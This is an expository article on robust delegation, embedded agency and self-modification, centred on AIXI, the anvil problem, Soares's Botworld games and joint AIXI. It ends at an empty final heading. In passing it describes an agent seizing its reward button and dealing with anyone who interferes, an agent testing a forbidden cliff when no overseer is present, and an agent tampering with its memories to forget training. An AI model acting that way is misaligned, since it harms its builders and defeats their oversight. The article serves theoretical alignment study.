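# Robust delegation and self-modification in agents that model themselves as outside the world

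## Agents outside their world and agents inside it

Robust delegation is the problem of getting a more capable successor to pursue its predecessor's goals reliably. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of safe AI, named the problem. They meant the term to cover cases as different as a person who builds an AI system, a program that rewrites its own code, and an agent that learns for so long that its early self could no longer follow its reasoning. Much of the difficulty comes from the standard mathematical model of a rational agent, which simplifies by placing the agent outside the world it acts on.

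### Agents, policies and goals

In this literature, an agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. It acts, receives a response from the world, and acts again. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write the history of these exchanges as $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$, where each percept $e_t$ consists of an observation and a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each possible history. It covers more than a plan because it specifies what the agent would do after anything it might see, including things it never will see. An agent can therefore learn, in the ordinary sense, while its policy stays the same. For example, a fixed policy can include the rule "after three failures with one tool, try the other."

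A utility function scores outcomes, or whole histories, by how far they satisfy the agent's goals. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the policy $\pi$ for which

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\,u(h)$$

is largest. Here $h$ ranges over the possible histories, $P(h \mid \pi)$ is the probability of a history if the agent follows $\pi$, and $u(h)$ is that history's score. Take a robot that repairs circuit boards in a workshop, and let its utility be the number of working boards at the end of the week. A policy with an 80% chance of 50 boards and a 20% chance of none scores 40, so the robot prefers it to a policy that is certain to yield 35.

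Self-modification is any action that changes the agent's own later policy, goals or reasoning. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) formally models two kinds. In one, the current action has its usual effect on the environment and also sets the agent's policy for the next step. In the other, the action sets the utility function for the next step, and the policy changes as a result. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) uses a broader definition that covers everything governing how the agent learns, including the range of hypotheses it can represent and the procedure by which it accepts or rejects edits to itself.

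*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) illustrates what is special about self-modification by comparing two actions. In the first, a robot alters its own circuitry with a soldering iron. In the second, the robot only pretends to use the iron, so well that no onlooker could tell the difference. The two actions differ only in what the robot does later.

The agent before a modification is the predecessor, and the agent that results from it is the successor. The same terms apply when an agent builds another agent instead of modifying itself. Suppose the repair robot rewires its controller to work faster, but the new controller mistakenly counts finished boards instead of working ones. The predecessor would have repaired 40 boards in the week. The successor finishes 100, of which 15 work. The week scores 100 by the successor's utility function but only 15 by the predecessor's,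 25 less than it would have scored without the change.

### The player and the robot

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a character called Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can think of it as a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. He may not know which game he is playing, but he is clever enough to hold every candidate game in his head in full. He never has to think about his own brain, because it isn't in the game and no sequence of button presses can alter it.

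A Cartesian agent models its own reasoning as outside the world, connected to it only by fixed channels for actions and observations. The name alludes to Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) credits the phrase "Cartesian dualist perspective" to 2012 work by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, and Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic". For Wyeth and Hutter, the assumption amounts to the agent having a fixed policy that nothing in the environment can overwrite. The agent's actions may still vary with what it observes.

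In their notation, an environment is a function $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$, the probability that the agent receives percepts $e_1$ to $e_t$ when it takes actions $a_1$ to $a_t$. The actions come from outside the environment, and no part of $\nu$ describes the machine that computes them. They have in mind AIXI, Hutter's uncomputable ideal agent, but the assumption that an agent is outside its environment is far more common. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes clean separation between agent and environment, through well-defined channels, as the typical assumption of single-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards.

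An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it models, and that world can change it. The repair robot is an embedded agent because its processor sits in the workshop, made of the same copper and silicon as the boards on the bench. A leaking pipe could ruin the processor, a visitor could reprogram it, and the robot's own arm can reach it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that embedded agents depend on their surroundings for resources and are vulnerable to spying, manipulation and damage from those surroundings.

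An agent can meet both definitions, since one concerns its model and the other its physical situation. A robot in a workshop may well run an algorithm whose model is Cartesian. The robot is then in the position of Demski and Garrabrant's character Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to improve, but it reasons like Alexei.

"Embedded Agency" lists four ways in which an agent like Emmy differs from Alexei. She has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about herself and improve herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. The paper warns against treating these differences as separate. Emmy can improve herself because she is made of parts. An environment much larger than she is may also contain copies of her, and then her decisions no longer enter the world at one clear place.

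Delegation follows from two of the four differences. The world is so much bigger than the agent that the agent may not currently be able to think well enough to reach its goals. Because it is made of parts, it can try to overcome this limit by improving itself, making tools or building a cleverer agent.

### Robust delegation

Demski and Garrabrant describe robust delegation as a special kind of principal–agent problem, the economists' term for a situation in which one party acts for another whose interests it may not share. For example, an employer can't watch everything a manager does. The relationship between an agent and its successor is more lopsided, in both directions. The predecessor decides exactly what the successor will be, which no employer can do with a manager. But once the successor exists, it has the advantage because it is much more intelligent than the predecessor.

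The problem takes three forms in their account. In the AI alignment problem, a human tries to build an AI system that will help with the human's goals. In the tiling agents problem, an agent tries to make sure that its future selves will keep helping with its own goals. (A property "tiles" when agents that have it are not motivated to remove it from their successors, so it repeats over time like tiles across a floor.) The third form is a harder version of the tiling problem, in which an AI system has to build a successor that is more intelligent than itself but still trustworthy and helpful. MIRI's *Robust Delegation*, the 2018 text of the same account, calls this stable self-improvement. As comparisons without AI, the account gives royal succession and the founders of an organisation who want it to keep to its purpose after they leave.

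Delegation is hard partly because the predecessor may not understand its own goals. If it can't write down exactly what it wants, it has nothing exact to check the successor against, and a rough substitute tends to fail once a capable agent optimises for it (Goodhart's law). It is also hard because a successor is worth building only if it will learn things the predecessor doesn't know and find actions the predecessor wouldn't have found. The predecessor therefore can't foresee the successor's particular actions, and has to base its trust on general reasoning about the successor, which these writers call Vingean reflection. An agent that accepts only proofs then runs into the Löbian obstacle, a limit from mathematical logic.

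Demski and Garrabrant think the problem of robust delegation starts before any betrayal by the successor, because nobody has satisfactorily defined what it would mean for a much more capable successor *not* to work against its predecessor.

### Why building a successor and staying the same are one problem

Demski and Garrabrant argue that the distinction between building a successor and continuing to exist is left over from the dualistic view. Choosing a successor is therefore a problem even for agents that never build another agent. Alexei can assume that he will still be the player tomorrow, but an embedded agent's future self is part of the environment, and what it will be like depends on what happens to it in the meantime.

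The repair robot could rewire its own controller, or it could build a second robot with the new controller, hand over its place at the bench and switch itself off. Either way, the same controller will be working on the same boards the next morning, so any reason to distrust it applies in both cases. Leaving the controller alone doesn't avoid the question, because the robot will still change over the next year as its parts wear, its memory fills up and it continues to learn.

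People find this odd. In a comment under Demski and Garrabrant's *Robust Delegation* (2018), the illustrated version of the account, Garrabrant suggested that changing oneself over time and changing a clone of oneself feel like different activities to humans because the first is much easier for them. He doesn't regard the difference as fundamental. Software can do both with about equal ease, so the human intuition is a poor guide here.

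Demski and colleagues build the same idea into their definitions. Their basic unit is the agent-moment, an agent at the time of a single decision, and a persisting agent is a collection of agent-moments grouped under one identity. One agent-moment trusts another, relative to a stated set of possible modifications, when it does not prefer to make any of them to the other, given the opportunity. The two need not belong to the same agent, so the definition covers a human and a machine as well as a machine and its later self. In MATS's *Abram Demski*, a description of his research stream at that mentoring programme, Demski also begins with an agent that trusts itself, which he calls the simpler but already difficult case, to find out when humans can justifiably trust AI systems.

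The argument seems right, but it shows only that the forms share a structure, not that they are equally hard. A later self normally begins with its predecessor's goals, and the danger is that they drift or that an edit damages them. A human who builds a machine must first give it those goals. Demski and Garrabrant call this task value loading and say that it comes up more directly when one constructs another agent. The theorems of Demski and colleagues use a single utility function and a single set of prior beliefs to evaluate every option, so they concern agent-moments that already agree on what is good. To apply them to a human and an AI system, someone would first have to show that the system has the human's goals.

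### Two directions of trust

The discussion so far has covered whether a predecessor can trust the successor it builds or becomes to serve its goals. The successor also has to decide how far to trust its predecessor. It inherits memories of events it can't revisit, conclusions whose derivations it may no longer have, commitments an earlier agent made, and goals it didn't choose. Accepting all of this without question would mean inheriting every mistake, but rejecting all of it would waste the predecessor's work and prevent any plan that spans both agents from succeeding.

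Demski and Garrabrant do raise the reverse question about goals. The successor has to respect the goals of a predecessor it can see is inconsistent, in situations the predecessor couldn't have understood. They compare this to helping a toddler pursue its goals. The toddler may be too irrational to count as pursuing anything. It may think in categories that make no sense to the helper, and the helper could make it appear to want almost anything by choosing the right questions.

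Agents can also be misled by conclusions they inherit. *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) studies language-model agents that pass notes, some of them out of date, to sub-agents. When a sub-agent received a stale conclusion and no current note to compare it with, every model tested tended to follow the stale conclusion, at rates between 0.69 and 0.97, and accuracy fell by 33 to 78 percentage points. The stronger models held up when they also received a corroborated current note, because they could compare the two. The models tested, which included some with 4 and 8 billion parameters, are small by present standards, and the rates may not carry over to large ones. Still, the sub-agents were in the same position as a successor that has its predecessor's conclusions and no way to check them.

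Researchers have studied predecessors' trust in successors far more than the reverse. Under Demski and colleagues' definition, tiling holds when earlier agent-moments trust later ones, and it does not require trust in the other direction. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes work on tiling and Vingean reflection as an inquiry into how agents might justify trust in successors that they cannot fully simulate. Goals are again the partial exception. Researchers in value learning study how a system can find out what its makers want, and those in corrigibility study how to build a system that lets its makers correct it. Memory gets less attention and is easy to overlook in the usual formalism. Demski and colleagues count any stored internal state as part of the observation, so a note from an earlier self is treated the same way as a thermometer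 reading.

A Cartesian model hides the problem of whether an agent can trust its future and past selves. In the model, one fixed policy produces every future action, so there is no later agent whose goals or reasoning could turn out different. The agent also receives an exact record of its past actions and percepts, so there is no earlier reasoner whose memories, conclusions or promises might be mistaken.

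## What an agent with a Cartesian model cannot represent

The clearest example of a Cartesian agent is AIXI, because Marcus Hutter defined it with a single formula, and one can identify the part that determines what the agent will do later. Nobody will ever build AIXI, but it matters because some researchers have treated it as the ideal that practical systems approximate. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) presents it as a mathematical solution to the AI problem, able to learn any learnable task and probably to learn it better than any other unbiased agent. A real system may make mistakes about itself because its processor is slow or its memory is small, but AIXI's mistakes can't be explained this way because it has unlimited computing power.

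### AIXI's decision rule

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the agent and its environment as two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. The agent writes its actions on one shared tape, and the environment writes percepts on another. Each machine also has a work tape for its calculations. The other machine can't reach this tape, so the model has a literal Cartesian boundary between the environment and the agent's thinking.

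In the notation of the previous section, AIXI's action at step $k$ of a life of $m$ steps is

$$a_k^*=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\;\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

Here $r_k$ to $r_m$ are the future rewards, and $\xi$ is the probability AIXI assigns to a series of percepts, given a series of actions.

The actions and percepts before step $k$ have already happened, so the formula uses them only as evidence and does not maximise or sum over them. AIXI uses the complete history without reducing it to a summary such as "the bench is clear", so it never encounters the same situation twice.

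The probability $\xi$ is a mixture over environments:

$$\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})=\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

Each $\nu_i$ is one hypothesis about how the environment responds to actions, and the class includes roughly every environment a program could simulate. The weight $w_i$ favours simplicity. In the usual version, a program of $\ell$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell}$, so a 10-bit program starts with eight times the weight of a 13-bit one. Experience then changes the relative weights. If a lamp lights up, and the shorter program gave this a probability of 0.1 while the longer one gave it 0.9, the odds of the shorter program relative to the longer one fall from 8:1 to 8:9. Hutter derives AIXI from the rule for an agent that knows the true environment, which he calls AIμ, by replacing the true environment with this mixture.

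The alternating maxima and sums describe planning. Suppose the repair robot has two steps left and one faulty board. Either chip A or chip B has failed, with equal probability, and replacing the wrong one ruins the board. If the robot replaces a chip at once, its chance of success is one half. If it tests the board first, it will find out which chip has failed before it has to choose, so testing has the value

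$$\tfrac12\max(1,0)+\tfrac12\max(0,1)=1$$

### The same maximiser at every later step

That value of 1 is correct only if, at the second step, the robot still has the goal of a working board and can still use the test result. Suppose the test sends a pulse through the bench that damages the controller, so that it will replace chip A whatever the test showed. The true value of testing is then $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot0=\tfrac12$. The formula cannot represent this damage, because it always takes the maximum at the second step, whatever happens on the bench. AIXI could reach the value of one half only indirectly, through a hypothesis about the environment in which the arm replaces chip A no matter what command it receives. Much of the dispute over AIXI is about whether indirect representations of this kind are good enough.

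The same assumption is easier to see when one writes the rule recursively, as Hutter also does. Let $V(h)$ be the value of having arrived at history $h$. Then

$$V(h)=\max_a\sum_e\xi(e\mid h,a)\,\bigl[r+V(hae)\bigr]$$

The $V$ in the brackets is the same function as the one on the left, with the same rewards and mixture. An agent that accounted for changes to itself would need to replace the bracketed $V$ with the value of whatever policy its machine will be running after action $a$ and percept $e$. It would also need probabilities for the different policies that might result, whereas AIXI averages only over the environment's possible responses.

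An agent's assumption that it will later act as it now plans can fail even if nothing modifies the agent. Hutter considers agents that look a fixed number of steps ahead instead of to the end of their lives. With a horizon of ten steps, an agent at step 1 plans as if its choice at step 2 will maximise the rewards up to step 10. At step 2, it maximises the rewards up to step 11 and may choose differently. If the end point is fixed, the later choice agrees with the plan.

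AIXI is also missing from its own class of hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter note that its actions are harder to compute than anything in the environments it considers, so a process outside the class generates part of the history. This violates realizability, the assumption that the true process behind an agent's experience is among its hypotheses. AIXI can tolerate the violation because its hypotheses only have to predict percepts and can take the actions as given. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes the alternative as a joint prior over agent and environment, which joint AIXI uses. Another approach uses reflective oracles to include the agent in its own class.

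### The argument and what it establishes

The argument that AIXI can't reason about its own modification runs as follows.

1. AIXI ranks an action only by the rewards that follow it in the environments it considers, weighted by their probability.
2. Each of these environments takes the agent's actions as given and returns probabilities for percepts. None of them contains the process that selects AIXI's actions.
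3. For every action still to come, AIXI fills in the one that maximises the same sum of rewards under the same mixture.
4. A self-modification matters because it changes how the agent selects its later actions.
5. By premises 2 and 3, AIXI has no way to describe a case in which an action or an outside event changes how it selects its later actions.
6. Therefore, by premises 1 and 4, AIXI can't count that change for or against an action.

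People often draw stronger conclusions from this argument than it justifies. It supports the claim that AIXI has no hypothesis in which something overwrites its policy, which one can check by reading the formula. To conclude that AIXI therefore misjudges some actions, one must also show that the missing hypothesis makes a difference to the rewards of an action the agent can take, and that no other hypothesis in the class leads indirectly to the right answer. To conclude that AIXI therefore loses its goals, one must show in addition that its actions can reach the hardware or code that does its reasoning, that one of the available changes would alter its goals, and that its mistaken ranking would put that change first.

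### An anvil, an upgrade and a change of goals

Suppose the repair robot runs a computable approximation of AIXI and receives a reward of 1 for each working board. It has never seen anything happen to its own processor, and for now, under its leading hypotheses, the processor is just another object on the bench. The robot will repair 40 boards this week if it works every hour. It considers four ways to spend the next hour instead of repairing one board.

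| Use of the hour | Reward by the Cartesian calculation | Reward that results |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a board as usual | 40 | 40 |
| Drop a heavy weight on its processor | 39 | 0 |
| Install a controller that plans better | 39 | 60 |
| Install a controller that counts finished boards | 39 | 15 |

The calculation gives 39 for destruction, improvement and corruption, because it subtracts only the lost hour. The robot turns down all three, so it avoids destruction and corruption by luck and misses the improvement. But if a visitor offers five working boards in exchange for dropping the weight or installing the controller that counts finished boards, the calculated reward rises to 44 and the robot accepts.

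Dropping the weight is a version of the anvil problem, named after an agent that drops an anvil on its own head because it doesn't connect the head with its thinking. Bensinger (2014) discusses it in *The Problem with AIXI* through a dialogue with an invented defender of AIXI. He thinks AIXI would not expect to stop existing after the blow, and that what it would expect instead depends on its past. If it has learned that grit on the camera lens spoils the picture, it might expect to see better with the camera out of the way. It might also expect to lift heavier things without a clumsy body.

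That last point is too strong. Cole Wyeth, in a much later comment under Bensinger's dialogue, points out that standard AIXI does consider histories that end. Some programs loop for ever without producing another symbol, and AIXI's mixture includes them. The probability of such an ending eventually approaches zero, but at a given moment it may still be the most plausible hypothesis. AIXI can therefore represent something like its own death as an end to its percepts. It would even have a reason to avoid it. Hutter assumes that rewards are never negative, and a history that has ended adds nothing further to the sum, so an early end is as bad as the worst possible life from then on. (If rewards could be negative, the same arithmetic could make an early end attractive.)

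Bensinger's other reply about death, that it would start with too little weight, still partly holds after this correction. He argues that a program with a special, so far unused rule for stopping is longer than one that simply carries on. He compares the agent to someone who has had a series of implausible accidents while making toast, and who has reason to expect another accident but little reason to expect that the next slice will end the universe.

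Partial damage is a better test than death. For example, heat could flip bits in the robot's memory while its camera and arm go on working. The damage changes the calculation that turns percepts into actions, but the percepts continue, so a hypothesis about their ending doesn't help. Bensinger's defender suggests giving AIXI an internal scanner that reports the state of each of its transistors. AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's readings very well. It would still plan as if its future actions will come from correct updating on its present memories, because its rule for choosing actions doesn't use the readings to check whether the rule still applies.

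The defender also proposes to leave AIXI's beliefs alone and train its behaviour. A human watches the agent and presses a punishment button whenever it goes near a cliff or begins to lift an anvil. Bensinger objects that the agent would learn only about dangers its trainers have thought of. He adds that a small punishment near the cliff's edge doesn't rule out a large reward at the bottom. The agent may also notice that punishments come only when a hand is near the button, and test the cliff when nobody is there. If it tampers with its recent memories, it may forget the lesson.

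Upgrades raise a similar problem. If someone rewarded AIXI whenever it made a change to its hardware that looked like an improvement, it would soon learn which changes please that person, but it would value the improvement for the reward. It would take into account the 60 boards that a better controller would produce only if some hypothesis about the environment already predicted them.

AIXI has no stored utility function to inspect. Its goal is to maximise the sum $r_k+\cdots+r_m$, and changing this goal would mean changing the code that computes and maximises the sum. The formula assumes that every later action will maximise the old sum, even after the agent has deleted the code that does so. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* formalises this mistake as the ignorant value function.

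A different failure often turns up in the same discussions. Bensinger expects AIXI to work out that the surest way to maximise its reward is to seize the reward button and deal with anyone who might interfere. This would be a disaster for the people who built it, but AIXI's goals would be unchanged, since it only ever valued the reward signal.

### Whether the agent could learn that it is embedded

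Humans aren't born with a theory of their own brains either, so one might expect AIXI to learn what it needs. Wyeth has discussed the anvil problem with Hutter and roughly summarizes Hutter's view in another comment on Bensinger's dialogue, but cautions that he can't say how Hutter would answer the dialogue itself. Hutter thinks the problem won't matter in practice because the agent will form a model of itself by watching itself act. A person writing on paper sees the words appear and a hand holding the pen. AIXI would similarly see its own arm and find compact explanations for the visible results of its actions. It would then learn about all of its hardware this way, except perhaps the part that produces and stores the actions.

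The exception is important because self-modification concerns exactly this part. Hutter's view still seems right for the rest of the body. The commenter itaibn0 describes an AIXI that runs on several machines in different places, which share their data. Whenever someone destroys a machine, the agent finds that it can no longer see or act in that place. After a few such losses, it has ordinary evidence that destroying the remaining machines would leave it unable to act anywhere, and it needs no concept of itself to draw this conclusion.

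Another commenter, dankane, extends the idea to the processor. Suppose AIXI discovers a large computer called BRAIN whose outputs always match its own. It may suspect that its actions affect the world only through BRAIN, and could check this by altering BRAIN in a harmless way. Bensinger replies that AIXI would still treat BRAIN as a tool, like a shovel or a remote-controlled robot, and would take less care with it than with something it regarded as itself. But people can be very careful with tools they can't replace. Dankane answers that AIXI could predict that without BRAIN its actions would no longer affect anything it observes, which gives it a reason to be cautious.

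V_V, a third commenter, goes further and argues that AIXI's class already contains the relevant hypotheses. It includes programs in which, after a certain action, the world ignores everything the agent does and hands control to a subroutine, which V_V calls AGENT. If dropping the anvil damages AGENT, such a program predicts low rewards, and AIXI will not drop it. The same reasoning works for the other entries in the table above. For example, a program in which the new controller takes over the robot's arm and produces 15 working boards would correctly give the corrupting edit a value of 15.

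This is the best objection to the argument, and it means that AIXI's lack of a hypothesis about itself isn't enough to make it misjudge an action. One reply from the argument's defenders is that the subroutine is always computable and AIXI isn't, so the class never includes an exact copy of AIXI or a successor equally hard to compute. AIXI has to use a mixture of approximations instead, and AIXItl, the bounded version discussed below, has the same problem with programs that exceed its limits. Whether an approximation is close enough depends on the case, but it very likely would be for a robot whose new controller miscounts boards.

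The more serious reply is that a program that describes the successor and the moment of the handover can start with very little weight. If including them takes 100 more bits than leaving them out, the longer program starts with $2^{-100}$, or about $10^{-30}$, of the weight of its rival. The two programs may predict exactly the same percepts until the first modification, in which case no amount of experience before then changes their relative weight. AIXI would get evidence that distinguishes them only after it had made the change.

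Cyan, a statistician who pressed Bensinger on this, thinks a program that has learned enough physics to predict the rest of the workshop already covers the processor, which obeys the same physics, so the program that needs extra bits is the one that makes an exception of the processor and has the agent carry on after the processor is destroyed. But itaibn0 points out that every hypothesis to which AIXI gives much weight must already treat the processor as special, because it has to connect the processor with AIXI's percepts and actions.

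A program that simulates the whole workshop down to the last atom must still accept AIXI's chosen action at some point, since premise 2 says that actions come from outside. The natural point is the wire from the processor to the arm. If someone cuts the wire beyond that point, the program correctly predicts that the arm will stop. If someone crushes the processor, the simulated processor stops computing, but the program still accepts AIXI's actions at the wire, and the simulated arm keeps moving. To predict this case correctly, the program needs an extra rule to stop accepting actions once the processor is damaged, and nothing in the agent's experience so far has required one. Explaining where the actions come from does not improve a program's score either, because AIXI scores its hypotheses only on percepts. A Cartesian agent can therefore learn a great deal about its arm and camera while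 remaining badly informed about its processor.

Watching other machines would help to some degree. A commenter called matheist imagines several copies of AIXItl in one room, able to see each other and read each other's percepts and rewards. The simplest program that explains all this data might compute every machine, including the observer, in the same way. If an anvil then falls on one machine and its data turns to garbage, the others have some reason to avoid anvils. Bensinger answers that AIXI can consider every hypothesis about what the world is like, but not every hypothesis about which part of that world it is. This is true of the formula, but it doesn't show that the watching machines would fail to avoid anvils, and nobody in the exchange proves the point either way.

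Another objection is that the anvil case has little to do with Cartesian models, because any agent that learns by trial and error is in danger in a non-ergodic environment, where some mistakes are irreversible. Cyan remarks that his own children would have been maimed or killed long ago without supervision, and nobody takes this as proof that children have the wrong model of themselves. V_V thinks humans cope through innate knowledge and teaching, and that something similar could in principle work for AIXI. More generally, no design can do well both in a world where opening the left-hand door permanently ruins the agent and in one where opening the right-hand door does, unless the agent knows beforehand which world it is in.

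Bensinger answers by distinguishing mistakes caused by too little data from mistakes caused by a bad starting assumption. All learners make the first kind. AIXI was supposed to avoid the second, but he argues that its prior is biased against hypotheses in which it is a physical thing. Comparing AIXI with AIμ, which knows the true environment from the start, gives a rough test, because any problem they share can't come from ignorance. AIμ would know that rewards stop when the anvil falls and would leave it alone, so the objection is largely right about the plain anvil case. To show that a Cartesian design causes problems of its own, one needs a case in which the agent fails however many times it tries.

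### An AIXI inside Botworld

Nate Soares of MIRI constructed such a case using AIXItl, Hutter's variant of AIXI that considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per cycle. Hutter argues that AIXItl is superior to every other agent within the same limits. Its computing time is of the order $t\cdot2^l$, so with programs of only 100 bits it needs about $10^{30}$ times as long as any one of them. Because AIXItl is computable, someone could build one in a large enough universe, and it would then be a physical object.

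The case takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid on which robots move about and carry cargo. Each robot's program sits in registers that are part of the simulated world, so other robots can read it. Soares's Precommitment game has two cells and five steps. Rob starts in the left cell with cargo worth \$1, and Omega starts in the right cell with cargo worth \$100. Rob's score is the value of everything that robots in the left cell hold at the end. Omega will trade its cargo for Rob's only if it can be sure that Rob will keep its side of the bargain.

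Omega checks that the first eight of Rob's registers contain, in a fixed and very simple form, a program that will drop Rob's cargo on the next step and then wait. It doesn't try to simulate Rob, and the remaining registers may hold anything. To win, Rob has to move right, replace its usual program with this one, drop its cargo on the third step, pick up Omega's on the fourth and return home on the fifth. The waiting program may hand control to another program when it finishes, so Rob can set up the last two moves in advance. A short hard-coded program does all of this and scores \$100.

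Suppose Rob runs AIXItl, with Rob's input register as its percept channel and Rob's output register as its action channel. Soares lets it play the game repeatedly, with the contents of Rob's registers carried over from one game to the next, so it can gather as much experience as it needs. It never gets the \$100, even by accident, because it chooses only what goes into the output register, while the registers that Omega inspects always contain AIXItl. A larger AIXItl would fail in the same way, and so would the full AIXI if Botworld could hold it. Even AIμ, which would know Omega's rules perfectly, would fail, so neither ignorance nor irreversible mistakes can explain the failure.

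Soares defends the game against the objection that Omega unfairly rewards a particular piece of code. He replies that it wasn't aimed at AIXItl and that an intelligent agent with enough practice ought to be able to meet Omega's terms. He adds a second game in which nobody reads any code. Rob and Omega get 2 each if both cooperate, and 1 each if Omega defects. Rob can get 3 and leave Omega with 0 by exploiting Omega's cooperation, but only after a long calculation to find out how. Omega can feel the heat of Rob's processor and defects whenever it warms up, so Rob should think little and take the 2. AIXItl gets 1 because it runs through its enormous list of programs at every step and has no action that would make it stop. One reader objected that a person couldn't stop their brain from giving off heat by an act of will either. Soares answered that human limits are a poor reason to accept the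 same limits in an ideal agent.

In both games, the agent affects the world outside its action channel, through the text of its program in the first and the heat from running it in the second. The Cartesian model has only one output channel, so AIXItl can't control the others. This supports the claim that a Cartesian agent does badly in some situations, but it doesn't show that the agent loses its goals. Rob fails to earn \$99 but still has the same goals afterwards.

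Another reader attributed the problem to the wiring. AIXItl computes a string of symbols, and somebody has to decide what the symbols do. If they only control Rob's movements, Rob can't rewrite its registers, but that is a limitation of the wiring, just as it would be if the wiring left out the command to move right. The obvious remedy is to connect AIXItl's output to its own source code. Soares had considered this, and he argues that it produces a different agent. After the first step, the machine runs whatever program AIXItl wrote into it, and Hutter's equations describe the machine only while it runs AIXItl. The results that made AIXItl attractive, such as the steady improvement of its model of the environment, no longer apply. The new program might not even have a model of the environment.

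In a third proposal, the robot saves a backup of AIXItl, runs the program that AIXItl has written until it halts, and then reloads AIXItl from the backup. Restricting the programming language can guarantee that every such program halts and leaves the backup unchanged. This answers the objection that no machine running AIXItl can ever rewrite its code, and the robot might well win Omega's cargo. But AIXItl still believes it is programming some other robot, and does not recognize that the backup matters. If the environment damages the backup, or Omega asks for that part of the memory to be cleared, AIXItl again cannot represent the effect on itself.

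Of the three arrangements, the one that connects AIXItl's output to its source code puts its goals at most risk. The agent has to choose its first rewrite when it has seen almost nothing, and it uses a formula that assumes the old maximiser will select every later action, whatever the agent writes. Most programs do nothing useful, so the rewrite will most likely stop the machine from working. It is less likely to produce a machine that competently pursues some other goal. Rob runs neither risk in these games because it controls only its movements and can't write to its own program, which Omega only reads.

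## Formal agents that include themselves in their model

Most proposed fixes for AIXI give it hypotheses about how it chooses its actions, but an agent can predict its own behaviour very well and still plan as if nothing could change it.

### Joint AIXI

The most direct repair treats the agent's actions as something to predict. Wyeth and Hutter define an agent called joint AIXI, which has one distribution for the whole history of actions and percepts:

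$$\xi_U(a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t)=\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t)$$

Each $\nu_i$ now generates the actions as well as the percepts, instead of waiting for actions from outside. To predict the next percept, joint AIXI conditions on the history $h$ so far and on the action it is considering:

$$\xi_U(e_t\mid h\,a_t)=\frac{\xi_U(h\,a_t\,e_t)}{\xi_U(h\,a_t)}$$

It then plans as AIXI does, with these predictions in place of AIXI's own.

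The agent's actions therefore become evidence about the world. Suppose the repair robot thinks its power supply is equally likely to be sound or failing. With a sound supply, it tests a board first 90% of the time and repairs 40 boards a week. With a failing one, it tests first 10% of the time and repairs 20. AIXI would expect 30 boards whether or not it tests, because only percepts change its weights. Joint AIXI expects $0.9\cdot40+0.1\cdot20=38$ boards if it tests and 22 if it doesn't, so it prefers to test, even if testing has no effect on the power supply. This reasoning is a form of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would most like to learn it had taken.

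Researchers usually assumed that an agent of this kind would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter found no proof of this in the literature, so they looked for one. In their very simple environment, the agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step and receives that digit as its reward. AIXI learns to predict this environment whatever it does, because one of its hypotheses is a short program that copies the action and doesn't have to predict it. Joint AIXI's hypotheses must also predict the actions, so an unlucky series of actions can give weight to hypotheses that are wrong about the percepts.

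They prove that such a series exists by adapting a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane. For some infinite sequence of actions, the probability of the correct digit drops below a fixed level under 1 infinitely often, so the probability of the whole series of percepts, given the actions, goes to zero. For example, if the correct digit gets a probability of 0.9 at a hundred steps, those steps alone reduce the probability of the series to about 0.00003 or less. AIXI's probability for the same series never falls below a fixed positive number.

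Normalisation removes this failure. Some of the programs behind $\xi_U$ stop producing symbols, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. Suppose the correct digit has a probability of 0.6, the wrong digit 0.01, and the remaining 0.39 belongs to histories that end here. Normalisation divides each digit's probability by the total for the two digits, which raises the correct digit's probability to $0.6/0.61\approx0.98$. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with this correction the predictions converge to the right percept in every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, even if an adversary picks the actions, as long as the interaction never ends. The uncorrected predictor's mistake in the copying environment was therefore to keep giving too much probability to the end of the history, not to expect the wrong digit. It is not known whether anything similar holds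 for environments that involve chance, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt it.

The negative theorem is about prediction when an adversary chooses the actions, so it may have little bearing on how joint AIXI would behave. Wyeth and Hutter make this assumption because joint AIXI is harder to compute than its hypotheses, which makes it difficult to guarantee anything about what it will do. No program can compute the bad sequences of actions. In practice, joint AIXI's own policy would choose the actions and might never produce a bad sequence. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

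Better prediction would not solve the problem of self-modification. Suppose joint AIXI controls the robot whose test pulse damages its controller, and is 99% sure of this damage. It correctly predicts that it will replace chip A, but doesn't use this prediction when planning. For the case where the test points to chip B, it compares both replacements and plans on the better one, which is B. A damaged controller would almost never choose B, so the agent treats this choice as evidence that no damage occurred. If a damaged controller would choose B with probability one in a thousand, and an undamaged one would certainly choose it, the agent's probability of damage falls from 99% to about 9%. Joint AIXI therefore values the test at 1, as AIXI does, although the test's true value is close to one half.

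### Reflective oracles and reflective AIXI

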